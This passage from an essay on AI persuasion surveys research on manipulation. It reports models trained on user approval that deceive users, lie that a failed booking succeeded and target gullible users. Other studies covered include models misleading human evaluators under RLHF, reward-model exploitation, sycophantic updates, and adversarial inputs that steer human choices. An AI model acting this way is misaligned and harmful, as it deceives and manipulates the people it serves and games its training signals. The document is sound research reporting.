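Training for advertising comes closer to AlphaGo's training. The survey *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) reports that researchers had already widely used reinforcement learning to improve measures of ad performance. Meta then tried it at large scale, training a model called AdLlama to rewrite advertisers' text so that more people would click on it (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025, *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*).

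They began with records of advertisers who had tested several versions of the same advertisement, with the same image and audience but different text. This gave them about 7 million pairs of texts in which one had a higher click rate. They trained a reward model on these pairs, then used reinforcement learning to make a small language model, with 7 billion parameters, write texts that maximized

reward − β × (divergence from the original model) − α × length.

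The second term is the same kind of penalty that kept Diplodocus close to human play. The third was needed because the texts became too long without it.

The reward model was weak. Given two new texts, it picked the one with more clicks about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If scores and click rates follow bell curves, that accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, even lower than the 0.3 in our earlier example. Its true accuracy was probably somewhat better, because chance also affects which text gets more clicks.

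Even so, training on it seems to have worked. For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good examples. The AdLlama group's click rate was 6.7% higher, at roughly 33 clicks per thousand views compared with 31. The 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 13%. Simply dividing each group's total clicks by its total views gives a gain of 13%.

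Better writing may not explain all of the increase in click rate. Advertisers chose which suggestions to use and could edit them, and those with AdLlama created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. Facebook's delivery system favours the versions that perform best, so giving it more to choose from could raise the rate even if the average text were no better.

Clicks also don't measure whether a text changed someone's mind. People may click out of curiosity, by mistake, or because they already wanted the product and the text made clear what was on offer. Jiang and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which are much rarer and therefore noisier. Training on clicks favours text that makes people look, but a text that tells uninterested readers everything they need to know might persuade them better and get fewer clicks.

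AdLlama had little opportunity to discover a new tactic. Its reward model learned only from advertisements that people had written, and AdLlama never received results from its own texts during training. Jiang and colleagues say that repeated rounds of training with real results might let such a system explore formats missing from the historical data.

When training went on too long, the predicted reward kept rising, but the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers treated this as a sign that the model was exploiting flaws in the reward model, and used a second reward model and a small number of human judgements to choose an earlier version. They were probably right, but the same precautions would also discard a strange text that worked on people. To find such a text, Meta would have had to show some of the odd outputs to Facebook users and count the clicks.

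### Training for approval

A model can also learn to influence people when its developers only want it to please users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They retrained the model after each round of conversations, so it could learn from its own successes, unlike the persuader in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

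The original model behaved almost entirely well, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

- When users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, the model encouraged them.
- When users were unsure about something harmful, the model left out the risks.
- When a booking tool failed, the model claimed that the booking had succeeded, or suggested that the user might not want to travel after all.
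- When users asked political questions, the model agreed even with extreme opinions.

In another test, only 2% of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify these users from their background information and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the change. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

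This shows that training on results can greatly change a model's behaviour, even when earlier safety training discourages the change. The resulting behaviours are familiar, since con artists also flatter people, lie to them and look for the most gullible. The simulation also made gullible users easier to spot than they would be in reality, because the researchers had a language model give them background traits that implied dependence on the chatbot.

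OpenAI ran into a milder version of the problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people and endorsed bad ideas, and it began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The few users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it, so a company looking only at their reactions would have concluded that it was an improvement. The incident was not an experiment, so it can't show whether the flattery changed anyone's opinions.

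OpenAI's training may have made GPT-4o more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger gain than the researchers achieved with their own training. The share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. The researchers had no access to OpenAI's methods, so they couldn't tell which part of the training was responsible or whether anyone had intended the gain. But the newer version responded especially strongly to the prompt to use facts, making more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

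Training a model on human approval can also reward it for being convincing when it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this with real evaluators, who judged computer programs and answers to questions. In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward usually comes from a model of people's judgements. The paper reported that when this reward was imperfect, the language models learned to persuade evaluators even when their answers were incorrect.

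For comparison, the researchers trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only for correct answers or programs that passed every test. These models were right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the questions, the training rewarded the final answer but not the explanation, so the explanations were generally unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. This also weakens the suggestion that training on mathematics will make models persuasive as a side effect, because a model can get better at finding the right answer without getting better at convincing people of it. People already defend wrong answers convincingly, so that tactic is not new.

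Competition for an audience can have similar effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users:

| Aim | Gain | What increased alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | Deceptive marketing, by 14.0% |
| Share of the vote | 4.9% | Disinformation, by 22.3%, and populist rhetoric, by 12.5% |
| Engagement on social media | 7.5% | Disinformation, by 188.6%, and promotion of harmful behaviour, by 16.3% |

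These are relative increases, so disinformation on social media could still be uncommon after nearly tripling. The problems appeared even when the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. Deception and populism are old tactics. All the audiences were simulated, so the gains don't show what would persuade real people. In the test with real people, telling a model to make things up did not make it significantly more persuasive. A company that trained its chatbot on simulated customers could therefore end up with more deceptive marketing but no increase in real sales.

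## Whether people respond to inputs no human would devise

The trained persuaders relied on familiar methods, but nearly all of them had learned from human writing or practised on models that imitate it. In a few experiments on vision, choice and the brain, researchers used an algorithm to search for inputs that would push people in a chosen direction, then tested those inputs on people. None of these experiments was about persuasion, but they are the most direct evidence on whether a search can find effective inputs that no person would have thought of.

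### Altered pictures

An adversarial example is an input designed to cause errors in a machine-learning model, usually a photograph in which an algorithm has slightly changed the pixels. These changes can make an image classifier label a bear as a truck, although people still see a bear.

If X is the altered picture, the algorithm adjusts its pixels to minimize

−log P(target class | X),

while changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount ε. To do this, it has to know how the classifier's answer depends on each pixel. Nobody can read this off a brain, which is the sceptics' point about attacking a computer from the outside.

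Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, got around the problem by using other networks as stand-ins. A picture that fools several networks will often fool another one the attacker has never seen. The researchers gave each of ten networks an extra layer that blurs a picture roughly as the eye does, then altered photographs to fool all ten at once. They showed 38 people the altered photographs, each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, and asked them to choose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

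In the most informative condition, both of the answers people could choose from were wrong. For example, a photograph of an aeroplane might be altered to make the networks more likely to label it "dog". If the alteration had no effect on people, they would choose "dog" half the time. They chose the targeted answer significantly more often than that, though the effect was clear only in their quicker responses.

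When people could choose the right answer, adversarial alterations to images caused more mistakes than the same alterations turned upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put this difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. People with unlimited time generally weren't fooled.

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the alterations much smaller, changing brightness by 2 to 16 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, compared with 32 or more before. In one experiment, people saw two copies of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, each altered towards a different class. In an example from Google DeepMind (2024), one copy is altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people are asked which is more cat-like.

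In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants chose the copy that the networks would choose about 53% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. With the smallest alterations, people chose that copy 52% of the time, and a neural network that had not been used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. We would see these rates if the alteration decided 1 in 25 of the human choices and about 18 in 25 of the network's, and the rest were random.

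People chose differently between the same two almost identical copies depending on which class the researchers asked about, so they weren't just picking the clearer one. But when the researchers asked what a picture showed, people made few mistakes even with the largest of these alterations.

An earlier critique, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with networks about adversarial images, and that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled which pictures and answers people saw. The later experiments address part of this criticism by comparing copies of the same photograph, but they also confirm that the effect is small.

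### An adversary trained on a model of people

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, searched for ways to influence choices. Their method resembles our developer's plan to practise on simulated residents:

1. Record how people behave in a simple task, and train a small neural network to predict each person's next action from what has happened so far.
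2. Freeze that network and train a second program, the adversary, against it. Reinforcement learning rewards the adversary when the network does what the adversary's designers want.
3. Let the adversary play against new people.

The researchers considered it unfeasible to train the adversary on people directly, because people respond slowly and the training needs a great many trials.

In the first task, a person repeatedly chooses between two squares and sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the adversary decides whether each square will pay. It tries to make the person prefer a target square, but it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it can't just reward the target every time. The predictive network was trained on data from 484 people. Against the adversary, 157 new people chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50%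 we might expect from equal rewards.

The adversary did this by hiding rewards. It rewarded the left square until the person settled on it, then assigned the right square's rewards to turns when the person was unlikely to choose right and so would probably miss them. People who tried the right square and got nothing usually returned to the left on the next turn, so the adversary put a reward on the right for that turn.

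The other two tasks gave the adversary different things to control:

| Task | What the adversary controlled | New people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | When each square paid | 157 | Target chosen 70% of the time |
| Press a key for common shapes but not for rare ones | The order of the shapes | 139 | 11.7 errors in 350 turns, compared with 9.5 in random order |
| Invest money with a partner | How much the partner repaid | 209 | Adversary earned significantly more than a partner who repaid at random |

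In the investment task, the person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could give any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled whatever the person gave, and the adversary decided how much to return. It began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. A second adversary, trained to equalize the two players' earnings, narrowed the gap in games with another 155 people.

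Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, instead of on human data. When tested on their model of people, it got the model to choose the target square only 58.1% of the time, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on that model. An adversary trained on a poor model of its target therefore loses most of its advantage, as the bargaining agents did when they moved from their practice partner to people.

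Nobody had taught the adversary any psychology, but its tactics are familiar. Swindlers have long paid back small sums to win trust before keeping a large one, and gambling machines keep people playing with occasional rewards. The adversary's advantage was its timing, since it could predict each person's next choice and place the reward accordingly. By the standard used here, this is an old kind of tactic, carried out more precisely than a person could manage.

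Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, invited teams to compete at influencing people's choices between two options, using either quantitative models of choice or psychological principles. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* reported the results in 2025. Loewenstein, in *Towards Choice Engineering*, reports that the model-based approach was the most effective. According to Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a model called CATIE did better than both Q-learning and the psychological strategies. So a good model can beat expert intuition at steering people, at least when the only way to influence them is to choose when to reward them.

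### Sentences that raise or lower brain activity

The same approach has worked with language, although the target was brain activity. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) studied a group of regions in the left half of the brain that respond to words and sentences. Five people read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. The researchers fitted a formula that predicted these regions' activity from the numbers inside GPT2-XL, an early language model, as it processed the same sentences.

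The researchers applied the formula to about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and picked the 250 that should cause the most activity and the 250 that should cause the least. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was in the first group and "We were sitting on the couch" in the second. In three new people, the first group produced 85.7% more activity than ordinary sentences and the second 97.5% less. When four other people saw sentences of each kind in blocks, the first kind produced 12.9% more activity and the second 56.6% less, so the size of the effect depended heavily on the experimental design.

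These sentences already existed, so the search stayed within human text, though Tuckute and colleagues say they "could not have come up with" the most stimulating ones in advance. They also had an algorithm rewrite random sentences to push activity up or down. In two people, the rewritten sentences raised activity by 57% but failed to lower it, probably because many of them resembled lists of words.

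Activity in this network was highest for surprising sentences that fell between normal and nonsensical, which suggests that it partly reflects how hard a sentence is to process. After accounting for surprise, the researchers detected no effect of whether a sentence was exciting or concerned other people's thoughts. They did not ask participants whether they believed the sentences, and the network's activity is not a measure of belief.

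The sentence about Turin strongly activates the language network without convincing anyone. "Your daughter is in intensive care" is easy to understand and can change a parent's whole day. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) points out, the language network "is not the whole mind". A chatbot also can't monitor a resident's brain activity and adjust its next sentence in response. According to *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), most research comparing language models with brains still uses prerecorded data, and systems that connect the two in real time are a future goal.

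### From these results to persuasion

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on both picture studies, sees a connection with persuasion. In a 2023 talk about the results, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he said that one of his greatest fears about AI was the targeted manipulation of people, and he imagined a system that generated video, audio and text for his particular brain. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look unusually untrustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues still considered it an open question whether such alterations could affect impressions like trust.

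The picture effects are small even under conditions that favour them. People had to choose between two nearly identical copies of a picture, with nothing else to base their choice on. A resident voting on a car-free centre would also be influenced by opinions, habits and neighbours. If a tenth of residents had no preference, and altering the campaign's pictures raised its share of their votes from 50% to 52%, one vote in 500 would change.

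Changes are also easier to hide in pictures than in text. A colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and an algorithm can alter all of them slightly without changing what the picture plainly shows. A short message has perhaps fifty words, all visible to the reader. A talking face or a synthetic voice would leave more room for hidden changes, so this limit applies mainly to text.

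The effects on choices were larger, but the tasks were much simpler than a conversation. People only picked a square, pressed a key or decided how much of 20 units to invest, and they saw the result of each square or investment immediately. A network with at most ten internal units could predict their behaviour, but one that small could not predict how a resident will respond to an argument about parking. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that their model predicts poorly in situations missing from the human data, and simulated listeners have the same problem with unusual remarks.

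In two of the three tasks, the adversary also worked by handing out money, which doesn't count as persuasion here. In the third, it only changed the order of some shapes, which led to about two extra errors in 350 turns. The investment task probably changed what people expected of their partner, but the researchers measured only how much people invested. None of the experiments on pictures, choices or brain activity tested whether anyone's opinions or values had changed.

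More recent experiments come closer to persuasion, but mostly leave out the search. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss financial and emotional decisions with chatbots, some of which had a hidden aim:

| Chatbot | Shifted towards harmful options, financial | Shifted towards harmful options, emotional |
|---|---|---|
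| No hidden aim | 35.8% | 12.8% |
| Hidden aim | 62.3% | 42.3% |
| Hidden aim and established psychological strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The chatbots had a large influence, and adding a set of known strategies didn't increase it. But the chatbots had not been trained against a model of people, so the experiment is little evidence of what such training would find. *When AI Persuades* (2026) describes misleading explanations as adversarial attacks, which succeed when a user trusts a wrong answer. In that study, too, the researchers chose which features of the explanations to vary.

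In one line of research, researchers fitted a model of how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to manipulate the explanations. This moved people's decisions towards the researchers' targets, often without people noticing anything odd. The work extends the method to human judgement, although deciding whether to follow a recommendation is still far from changing one's politics. Work on pictures has also continued, including *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) and *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), but it concerns perception rather than judgement.

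Despite these limits, the picture experiments give the first position some support, because they refute the claim that only inputs devised by humans can steer people. An algorithm chose a pattern of tiny pixel changes that people might dismiss as noise, and the pattern shifted their choices in the direction the algorithm had predicted. The checks that Mercier says we apply to what others tell us offer little protection here, because the pattern contains no claim to check.

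How strongly the patterns support the case for new persuasive tactics depends on why they work. If they exploit accidental flaws in the brain, people's opinions may have similar flaws, and a persuader might be able to use them without offering anything we would recognize as a reason. A commenter discussing *Ironing out the squiggles* suggested that human values might have adversarial examples too.

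Another participant in the online debate draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that the same patterns work on systems built very differently, so they probably depend on something that any good observer learns to use. The experiments give this view some support. Elsayed and colleagues note that alterations designed to fool more networks sometimes look more meaningful to people. For example, a patch that makes classifiers label an image as a toaster looks rather like a toaster. Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks have become sensitive to the same subtle regularities in natural images.

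If persuasion works similarly, a message that a search algorithm finds to persuade most residents will probably contain something they already respond to, such as evidence, fear or friendliness, even if nobody has combined them that way before. A message that exploits one resident's quirk could be much stranger, but the algorithm would need either many trials on that resident or an extremely accurate model of them to find it.
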